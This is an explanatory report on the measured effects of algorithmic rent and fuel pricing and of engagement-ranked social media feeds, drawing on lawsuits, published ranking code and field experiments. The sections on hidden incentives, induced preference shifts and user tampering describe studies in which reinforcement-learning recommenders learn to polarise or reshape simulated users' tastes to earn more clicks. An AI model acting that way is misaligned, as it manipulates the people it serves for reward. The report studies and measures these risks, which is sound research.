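Landlords' costs are not public, but researchers can infer them from rents by assuming a theory of how landlords set those rents. Suppose two identical buildings charge $1,525 and $1,500, and only the first has many neighbours that use the same software. If each landlord maximises its own profit, the first must have costs about $25 higher, for no visible reason. If users of the same software maximise their joint profit, the first has more market power, and its costs can be the same as the second's. The actual test applies this reasoning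 to the number and similarity of nearby buildings, which should affect competition but not costs, to find which theory leaves less unexplained variation in costs.

Before RealPage bought LRO, the joint-profit theory fitted better for the users of each product. The test statistics were 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO, both above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. The result held when buildings under the same management company were treated as a single seller.

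The test found coordination among users of the same product, but no significant sign of it between users of the two products. Of all the field evidence, this comes closest to a test of separate pricing systems that compete in one market. It may have missed a weak effect, but it does not support the idea that the two products learned to cooperate.

The result for LRO is also hard to explain by private data alone. In its 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, the US Department of Justice said LRO did not need the same type and quantity of competitors' private data as YieldStar. If LRO's users still priced as a group, pooling that data may not be essential for that. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest several other explanations, including errors in estimating demand caused by ignoring competitors. They had no access to the code and could not tell which one was responsible.

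### Two estimates of the cost to tenants

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent of an apartment with the software in 2019, and would have added $53 if the two products had priced together after the takeover. They apply the $25 to 4.2 million apartments. That comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, which doesn't match their annual total of $1.5 billion. They consider the estimate a lower bound, because landlords without the software would probably raise their own rents in response.

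The extra rent is modest partly because coordinated landlords recapture few of the tenants they lose. Of every 100 tenants who leave one of their buildings over a rent increase, about 79 move to rental housing outside the data, mainly smaller buildings. If the other 21 spread evenly across the buildings in the data, about seven move to a building that uses either pricing product, and fewer to one that uses the same product.

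The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published a much higher estimate in December 2024. *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the US housing advocacy group NLIHC, puts the cost at an average of $70 a month for each apartment in buildings with the software, and at more than $3.8 billion for 2023. The council's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates only the effect of coordination, not the overall effect on rents, so the $70 leaves out any benefit from software that lowers rents sooner in a downturn.

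| | Calder-Wang and Kim | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monthly rent per apartment with the software | $25 in 2019 | $70 in 2023 |
| Annual total | about $1.26 billion | over $3.8 billion |
| Did landlords coordinate? | Tested against rents and occupancy | Assumed |
| Who coordinates with whom? | Users of the same product | Users of both RealPage products |
| Effect of coordination on tenants' choices | Modelled building by building in ten cities | Read off a straight line between two published averages |

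Much of the difference comes from a straight-line assumption in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024). The appendix takes two figures from an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, in which a single building that raised its rent by 1% lost 4.79% of its tenants, while all the buildings raising rents by 1% together lost 1.93%. If a quarter of apartments use the software, the Council assumes that the loss their landlords face is a quarter of the way from the first figure to the second. A textbook pricing formula with constant costs then gives a rent increase of about 4.9%, or $73 on a rent of $1,500.

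Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the two figures to 3.26% and 1.30%. With these, the same formula gives 8.5%, or about $127. Their own model uses the revised figures but gives only $25, because it accounts for where tenants move and keeps the two products separate. The Council's number is best read as the cost of coordination if every user of both products took part and the straight line were accurate.

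### Online shops

The evidence on prices is thinner for online retail. Many sellers use repricers, programs that set a price by applying a fixed rule to a rival's price, usually without any learning. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Musolff's 2022 work on repricing at Amazon, along with Brown and MacKay, as finding that repricers can raise prices. That finding doesn't include an estimate of the size of any increase across Amazon as a whole.

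In the allergy-drug data, Brown and MacKay found that price differences between retailers were correlated with differences in how fast they could reprice, as their theory predicts. But a retailer with faster software might also have lower costs or different customers, and five retailers are too few to rule this out.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can question how the petrol study identified adopters. A December 2020 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) classed about 30% of stations as adopters, compared with about 20% in the accepted version, although the stations and their software were the same. The main pattern survived, which is reassuring, but the exact percentages depend on the economists' definition of an adopter. Random mistakes in the classification would tend to hide an effect. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. For example, a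 station might be classed as an adopter because a new owner repriced more often, when that owner had also decided to compete less.

The rental study has a smaller problem of this kind. Its records list each building's 2019 manager for every earlier year too, so some buildings count as adopters too early. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that this makes coordination harder to detect.

Sceptics also point out that higher prices are not necessarily above the competitive level. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that from 2012 to 2019, landlords without the software charged only 70–80% of the markup that would have maximised their individual profits. Software that corrected this would raise rents even if every landlord competed fully. Rents across the market would still drift upward because of the software, but there would be no collusion to remedy.

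Pooled information could have a similar effect. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, examines whether the rent increases come from landlords knowing more about the market. Two of the researchers on the draft also worked on the earlier test for joint profits. In theory, shared data can change prices even if each landlord still maximises their own profit. The earlier test compared only competition and joint profits, so it could favour joint profits even if a third explanation were closer to the truth.

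Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, writes that learning algorithms raising prices above the competitive level has "not yet been documented in actual markets". He cites the petrol study as evidence of harm, but treats it as a case of software from an outside supplier, and names a2i Systems, whose product German stations widely adopted. On this reading, the study doesn't confirm that the collusion separate programs learn in simulations also happens in real markets.

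Harrington also doubts that a shared supplier alone raises prices. A supplier earns money by selling software, and a landlord or petrol station may not want software that sets its prices above those of rivals without it. In his model, adopters who decide independently charge the same on average as non-adopters, however many firms adopt. Adopters' prices rise with the number of adopters only if they adopted as part of a coordinated plan. Calder-Wang and Kim found this pattern in the neighbourhoods they studied, but differences in costs could also produce it, so it doesn't prove coordination on its own.

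Some of the most realistic-looking simulations can't show whether software had already raised rents. Baek and colleagues, for example, chose the costs in their Boston simulations so that the observed rents counted as competitive.

### How large an effect the evidence supports

The petrol estimate is the best supported. Margins rose about 15% at stations that adopted the algorithms, and 30–40% in small markets where every station did. The pattern across stations is better supported than the sizes of the increases. For American apartments, $25 a month is a reasonable central estimate of how much coordination among users of the same product added to rent, if the model of tenants' choices is roughly right. The $70 figure needs stronger assumptions. Brown and MacKay's 5% for allergy drugs is a model's prediction for one product category.

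These figures don't carry over to most places where the software is now used. The rental data end in 2019, and RealPage introduced its newer product, AI Revenue Management, in 2020. Fuel retailers in other countries use similar software, but the petrol estimate comes from Germany. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City have sued over software from Rainmaker, but their claims about prices are allegations, with no estimate comparable to those for petrol and rents.

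## How ranking for engagement changes what people see, post and want

Pricing software changes a price that anyone can see, but a feed shows each user a different list of posts, so its effects are harder to follow from outside. Those effects can build up through four feedback loops, which involve the ranking models, the people who post, users' tastes and rival platforms. All four start with how the software scores a post.

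### One score for each post

In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish the formula behind its feed, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. X has published newer versions since, and heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* goes through the steps in the version of January 2026. The software first gathers candidate posts, some of them from accounts the user follows. A model then reads the user's history of likes, replies, blocks and time spent, and estimates how likely this user is to do each of about 15 things with each post. Some of these are welcome, such as liking the post or watching more than half of a video. Others are unwelcome, such as muting the author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

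score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Unwelcome actions have negative weights. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top.

An invented example with two posts and two actions shows how much the weights matter:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user likes it | 5% | 3% |
| Chance that the user comments | 1% | 4% |
| Score if a like and a comment both count 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
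| Score if a like counts 1 and a comment counts 15 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

With equal weights, posts A and B score nearly the same. A comment weight of 15 gives B more than three times A's score, although neither the posts nor the user has changed. A would rank first only if a comment counted for less than two-thirds of a like.

Companies change these weights often. The best-known case is Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which favoured posts that started conversations. In the weights Twitter first published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added its current working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. By then a reply was worth only five reposts. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just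 Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the main weights as 20 for copying a link to the post, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

With those weights, A scores 0.075 and B scores 0.215. Adding a 1% chance that the user would copy a link to A would raise its score to 0.275, above B's. Negative weights can matter as much. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, puts the August weight for "not interested" at −43.2 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. At that weight, a 0.5% chance that the user would tap the button would lower B's score by 0.216, to about zero. An infuriating post can therefore rank badly if the people it infuriates tap that button instead of replying.

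Which actions a ranking formula counts also matters. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out how long a user pauses on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed that, because people linger on trashy content that they would never share. The 2026 formula counts long pauses.

### The models learn from behaviour they caused

The models that produce the score learn from how users responded to earlier posts. Users could respond only to posts they saw, and an earlier version of the ranking had chosen most of those. Each new model therefore learns from behaviour that the previous one helped produce.

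Suppose a user would click on one in ten cycling videos and one in ten cooking videos. The software shows ten of each, and by luck the user clicks on two of the cycling videos and none of the cooking ones. The software estimates the chance of a click at 20% for cycling and 0% for cooking, so it shows only cycling. After a few hundred more videos, its estimate for cycling has fallen to the correct 10%, but its estimate for cooking is still 0% because it never showed another cooking video. The user's click history contains only cycling videos, although their tastes haven't changed.

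Real systems are less crude than this. According to Mick, for example, X shows some new posts from smaller accounts to strangers, which gives the model some evidence it would otherwise lack. But the loop is visible in what platforms have published. Social Media Today reports that X's model adapts to the last 128 posts a user engaged with. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics explains that on Twitter in 2023, early reactions to a tweet soon outweighed everything else in the prediction, so the first few minutes strongly influenced who saw it later.

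The published code doesn't show how far this narrows what people see. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that two models trained on the same records with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different records with the same algorithm, and platforms can't release the records without exposing their users. Even a known change to the formula has an uncertain effect. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the posts' reach could have grown by more or less than that, depending on how users reacted and how the software responded to those reactions.

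### Authors learn what ranks well

An author may notice that their calm video about tyre pressure reached few people while one asking whether cyclists should pay road tax reached many, and so end the next video with a question. When enough authors do this, more of the posts the software can choose from are written to draw replies, so even a user whose predicted tastes stay the same sees more of them.

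After X's August release, several sites published advice based on the code. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians how reply loops, video posted directly to X and penalties for links affect the promotion of their music. The Space Lab told creators to make posts that people will want to send, quote or discuss. Such articles are evidence that people who post on X are trying to fit the ranking, but they do not show how many follow the advice or how posts changed as a result.

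X's own precautions are better evidence that people adapt their posts to the ranking. Mick found in the code that X labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the label for replies, predicted replies to such a post don't count in its ranking, though Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this step on. X also keeps private the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that people can't write posts to slip past them, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X would have little reason for either measure if people ignored the ranking when they post. The code can't show how much this loop has changed what people post.

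### Predicting tastes and changing them

A recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it learns more about its users, or if its users change and become easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. A feed can cause such a shift by changing its mix of users, for example if people with moderate views leave and people with extreme views stay, or by changing what the same people click on.

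Such a shift isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is what its designers intended. The designers of a news recommender usually want it to identify people's interests, but its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it identified those interests or changed them.

Krueger and colleagues separate three questions about a system's incentive to change its users. The incentive is present if changing users would improve the system's results. It is revealed if the learning method would pick up on it given enough practice, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it actually acts on it. A recommender can therefore work for years in a setting where changing its users would improve its results, and never learn to do it, because its training method hides the incentive.

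### The next click and the next hundred

Whether the incentive stays hidden depends largely on how far ahead the software optimizes. As an invented example, suppose a user clicks on 10% of calm posts and 5% of angry ones, but would click on 20% of angry posts after seeing five of them. Over 100 posts, the user would click on about 10 if all were calm. If all were angry, the first five would bring 0.25 clicks on average and the other 95 would bring 19.

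Software that maximises only the next click shows a calm post every time, because the chance of a click is 10% rather than 5%. Researchers call such a system myopic. The gain from changing the user comes later, and the system's training doesn't credit that gain to the earlier posts. Software that maximises clicks over all 100 posts can gain more by showing the five angry ones. In the Q-learning formula from the pricing experiments, a myopic system has a discount factor δ of 0, while a long-horizon system has one close to 1.

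Tastes can drift even under a myopic system. In a modified example, the user starts out clicking on 11% of angry posts and 10% of calm ones, and each post slightly increases the user's taste for posts of the same kind. The software shows angry posts because they get more clicks, and the user's taste for them grows. The software gave up no clicks to change the user's taste, and nothing in its training rewarded the change.

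Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users. All the users began with similar tastes, and their choices became easier to predict as their tastes moved towards certain points. The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the myopic one. When the same posts were judged by the users' original tastes, the myopic recommender scored 1.99 and the long-horizon one −0.08, which means the more engaging feed was worth nothing by that measure. The myopic recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly.

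Carroll and colleagues chose the setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences, and they say not every real setting will be like that. They also propose penalizing systems for such shifts. They write that the degree of manipulative influence on real platforms "has yet to be measured".

### How a hidden incentive can come out

Krueger and colleagues found that companies can't always solve the problem by training their software on the next click alone. They had a program play a small game against its own previous move. If the program cooperated, it lost half a point in the current round and gained one point in the next, so a program trained only on the current round should never cooperate. Cooperating resembled showing posts that lose clicks today and gain more tomorrow. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that never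 does averages −0.5.

Ordinary myopic programs passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. Each program was still myopic, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate, because programs that happened to cooperate had higher scores when it was time to copy the best.

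Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 failed in another way, without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last move, so it credited cooperation with points that its earlier cooperation had earned.

Social media companies may do by hand what population-based training does automatically. If engineers run two versions of a feed for a month and keep the one people use more, they select for long-run use, even if each version predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't study this case, but the same logic applies, so an inspector who reads only the training objective could miss the incentive.

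On a simulated news site, users were designed to become more interested in a topic after seeing an article about it, and to come back more often if they liked the top article. Their tastes therefore drifted whichever training method the recommender used. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests move faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, the site typically had only one type of user left. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Weaker ones caused less drift with population-based training than without it.

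Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it made. The remedy worked in the small game but not on the simulated news site.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies software that takes later clicks into account when it chooses what to recommend. The software is rewarded for clicks, and a recommendation can change a user's opinions in ways that lead to more clicks. Tampering is "learnable" if the software could increase its reward by influencing opinions. The software "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it if recommendations had no effect on later opinions.

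The definition nearly separates predicting tastes from changing them, though it may also include some accidental drift. For example, a myopic system that had made a user angrier would then recommend angrier posts, which it would not have done if recommendations had no effect on users. Nobody can run this comparison on a real platform, because it requires training a copy of the software on users whom recommendations don't affect.

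The software can exploit people's opinions without any record of them, because opinions affect what people click. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but an article about national politics will probably interest only Alice.

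In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning program made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One of the five types of user, the "strong left", began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research in which exposure to opposing views could increase polarisation, that each post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

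The trained program showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, when these users were further to the left, it showed them mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists centrist posts because its choices couldn't shift them. It also used the strategy on types of user that weren't included in its training.

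By a rough calculation, showing right-wing posts to a strong-left user can bring more clicks overall. If the user's tastes never changed, they would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing posts. If the right-wing posts raised the chance of a click to 75% by the halfway point, the last 15 posts alone would bring about 11 clicks.

Yet a much simpler program got about as much engagement. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the software learned to polarise people when a safer method would have done about as well. A company could also take it as good news, because it would lose little engagement by avoiding the harmful strategy. The simpler program still polarises some users by chance, through its random posts.

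The simulation's main weakness is that the software could only discover a rule the researchers had put there. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, but large platforms use more complicated methods with no such guarantee. The experiment shows that a program can find a manipulative strategy where one exists and increases its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say it contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in practice.

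Some of the conditions exist outside simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's published work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, and YouTube has used the technique. At least in this line of research, though, researchers have so far seen feeds change people's tastes, deliberately or not, only in models. Experiments on real users have looked for changes in attitudes, with mixed results.

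### Rival platforms copy what holds attention

People's time is limited, so a platform that holds their attention for longer takes some of that time from its rivals. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes a day on each of two apps. One app adopts a more absorbing feed, and the person now spends 45 minutes on it and 20 on the other. The other app copies the feed, and both end up with 40. Neither company is ahead, but the user now spends 80 minutes a day instead of 60. If only one company went back to its old feed, its app would drop to 20 minutes.

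Of the four loops, this one is most like the two petrol stations, because a company that changes course alone loses users to its rival. The other three can operate within a single company.

Platforms are clearly converging. Kumari reports that X now opens on the "For You" feed, which includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and Social Media Today says TikTok popularised this approach. The Space Lab sees a similar trend towards rewarding shares on Instagram. It is harder to show that competition is the cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that ranking by predicted engagement follows a well-known template. Each company could have adopted it because it worked on its own users.

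If competition is the cause, it could affect users' tastes as well as the time they spend. Rivals that copy the most successful feed and add their own variations are like the programs in Krueger and colleagues' small simulated game, where copying the best performers brought out an incentive that each program's own training had hidden. Platforms could similarly drift towards feeds that change their users, even if every company trained its software only on the next click. This is an analogy between a game and an industry, and the evidence from real platforms so far shows only that they copy each other.

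## What experiments on real feeds have measured

In the simulations, feeds changed users' tastes because researchers had designed the simulated users so that their tastes could change. Other researchers have altered the feeds of real people on Facebook, Instagram and X, and have used automated viewers on YouTube. They measured how long people use a platform, what they see there, and what they think afterwards, which public debate often confuses. Ranking clearly affects how long people stay and what they see. Its measured effects on opinions are small, and several large experiments found none.

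### How the researchers changed the feeds

The largest experiments came from a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranking but showed users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. A third experiment removed reshared posts, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*.

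Three other groups studied Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, without the company's help. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users to rate tweets from both kinds of feed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds as they scrolled (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users to stay on either X's ranked "For you" feed or its chronological "Following" feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

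| Study | People | Length | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months, 2020 | Ranked or chronological feed |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | September to December 2020 | Posts from like-minded sources |
| Milli and colleagues | 806 Twitter users | Surveys over two weeks, February 2023 | Nothing in the feed itself; users rated tweets from both |
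| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users | 7 weeks, summer 2023 | Ranked or chronological feed |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | 10 days, summer 2024 | Number of hostile partisan posts |

Several of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th.

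### Time spent

People use ranked feeds more than chronological ones. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed "substantially decreased" the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the drop at around half, which is probably too high. The paper compares participants with the average American user of each platform, and on Facebook the amount by which participants' time exceeded that average fell by roughly half.

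The change on X was smaller. Gauthier and colleagues moved some users of the chronological feed to the ranked one, and 82% of them used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed. A combined index of engagement rose by 0.14 SD. Users who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one engaged slightly less, by 0.06 SD, though that difference could be due to chance.

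Removing one kind of post seems to reduce engagement much less than removing the ranking. When Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile partisan posts down the feed, they found no significant change in how often people opened X, how long they stayed or how often they liked and reposted. Among political posts, the hostile ones also drew no more engagement than the moderate ones. But this comparison covers only posts that X's software had already selected, and a hostile post that bored people might never have reached the feeds in the study.

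If the first result held for a whole platform, X could show much less partisan hostility without losing many users to its rivals, and competition would be a weak justification for keeping it. But the experiment lasted only ten days, and a study of its size could miss a 1 or 2% loss in time spent, which a company that depends on advertising would notice. Longer use also doesn't necessarily mean that users value the time. Economists have tested this by asking students what they would pay for TikTok and Instagram to disappear.

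### Posts seen

Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and were more hostile to the user's opposing party (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD.

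Overall, users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones by 0.18 SD. The ranking therefore showed people political tweets that they would react to but, when asked, would rather not see.

An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from each user's 20 or so tweets, the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but also more one-sided. Almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A second version, which broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, largely avoided this problem. Both simulations chose from only those 20 or so tweets, about half of them picked for engagement,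 so they don't show what a platform could do with every post available to it.

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two feeds on a larger scale. Several hundred participants installed software that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, collecting more than 268,000 posts from each.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
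| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative in content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal in content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The largest change is the loss of more than half of the posts from news organisations. There is also a modest tilt towards conservative posts. Nobody outside the company can say whether the company intended this tilt or whether it was a by-product of ranking for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. That finding doesn't prove the tilt was a by-product, but it is more consistent with a by-product than with an owner's instruction.

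Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, on both Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook it also contained fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Facebook's ranking had therefore been showing users less political and untrustworthy content but more incivility. X's ranking increased the share of political posts, so the effect of ranking on one platform is weak evidence of its effect on another.

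On YouTube, viewers' own choices seem to matter more than recommendations in determining how partisan their viewing is. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2023) compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that followed only YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. Earlier audits also used bots to follow recommendations, but had no real user's choices to compare them with. On average, the bots that relied on the recommender watched less partisan material than those that kept copying a person, and the gap was largest for people who watched the most partisan material.

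Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots that copied partisan viewers' choices switch to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting the old preference, whatever the bot had watched before. The home page changed more gradually. These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes people towards extremes. But bots have no tastes to change, so the method can't detect whether recommendations change what people want to watch. Years of earlier recommendations might also have shaped some of the choices that the bots copied.

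### Opinions and feelings

After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party), polarization over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They describe these results as precisely estimated, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a measurable effect.

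Piccardi and colleagues did find a change. They had a language model check each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. About 11% of the posts in the average participant's feed were hostile by this measure. For the last seven of the ten days, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their own politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

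Each group had its own control group, and everyone rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility, but the effects are less certain than that comparison suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the effects last. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

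One half of the experiment removed 91% of hostile posts and the other added only 23%, yet the effects were about the same size. The added posts may have had more effect because they all came from the participant's own side, or the similarity may be partly due to chance, given how wide the intervals are.

This experiment doesn't necessarily contradict the ones on Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues changed one feature of the feed that they expected to polarise people, while a chronological feed changes many. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political ones, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. Milli and colleagues, who asked people how they felt after each tweet, found that ranked tweets made them feel 0.17 SD worse about the other party. They caution that such reactions may not last.

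### Whether switching the ranking off undoes its effect

About three-quarters of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited were already using X's ranked feed, because it was the default. The rest had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, which gave them two experiments. In one, 1,206 users of the chronological feed either stayed on it or were switched to the ranked feed. In the other, 3,759 users of the ranked feed either stayed on it or were switched to the chronological feed.

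| Percentage-point change in the share of users who… | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. If switching the ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on, the second column would show falls about as large as the rises in the first. Switching the ranking on moved opinion 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and current-affairs questions. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party, so the results match those of the Meta experiments on the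 outcome they all measured.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the accounts people follow. Users who tried the ranked feed discovered and followed conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After the seven weeks, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Someone who had used the ranked feed for years would have followed such accounts long before the experiment, and would still see many of their posts after switching to the chronological feed. This could also explain why the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in the Meta experiments.

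However, nobody in the study had the ranking switched on and then off again, so the claim that its effect lasts rests on comparing two groups of people, one of which had actively chosen the chronological feed. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits did not change the results, but people who want more control over their feed may also respond to it differently. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the ranking, offer an early sign that the explanation is right. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving during the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, but that effect was not significant at the threshold that experiment's researchers had set.

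### What changing one feed at a time cannot detect

Even the Meta experiments included only tens of thousands of people, a tiny fraction of users. Everyone else kept the ranked feed, so a population-wide shift would have affected the treated and control groups alike.

A simple formula shows the consequence. Suppose a user's hostility towards the other party is

hostility = b + d × (1 for a ranked feed, 0 for a chronological one) + s × (share of all users with ranked feeds)

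Here b is the hostility that would exist without any ranking, d is the direct effect of the user's own feed, and s is the effect that reaches the user through everyone else. Nearly all users have ranked feeds, so the share of users with ranked feeds stays close to 1 when researchers switch a small sample to chronological feeds. If d is 1 degree and s is 5, hostility is b + 1 + 5 in the ranked group and b + 5 in the chronological group. The experiment measures a difference of 1 degree, although ending ranking for everyone would lower hostility by 6. If d were zero, it would measure no effect, however large s was.

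Milli and colleagues make this point about the work of Guess and colleagues, using the economists' term "general equilibrium" effects. It also applies to the audit by Milli and colleagues, because the newest tweets come from people who may have learned to write what the ranking rewards. The experiments that did find effects have the same limit, because their results of 2 degrees and 0.12 SD measure only d. Including s would not necessarily make the harm larger. If more angry posts drove many people to ignore politics, the effect on the whole population could be smaller than the effect on one user.

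A test on one participant would also have missed the harm in Germany's small petrol markets, where margins rose only once every station had the pricing software. An economist who installed it at one randomly chosen station in each town would have found no increase and might have concluded it was harmless.

### The sceptics' reply

The summary of the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a podcast interview with Guess, concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". Someone who accepts the Meta results could add that if believers in a population-wide shift can explain away every null result by saying the real effect lies outside the experiment, no result could count against them. Their claim would then have weak support, however plausible.

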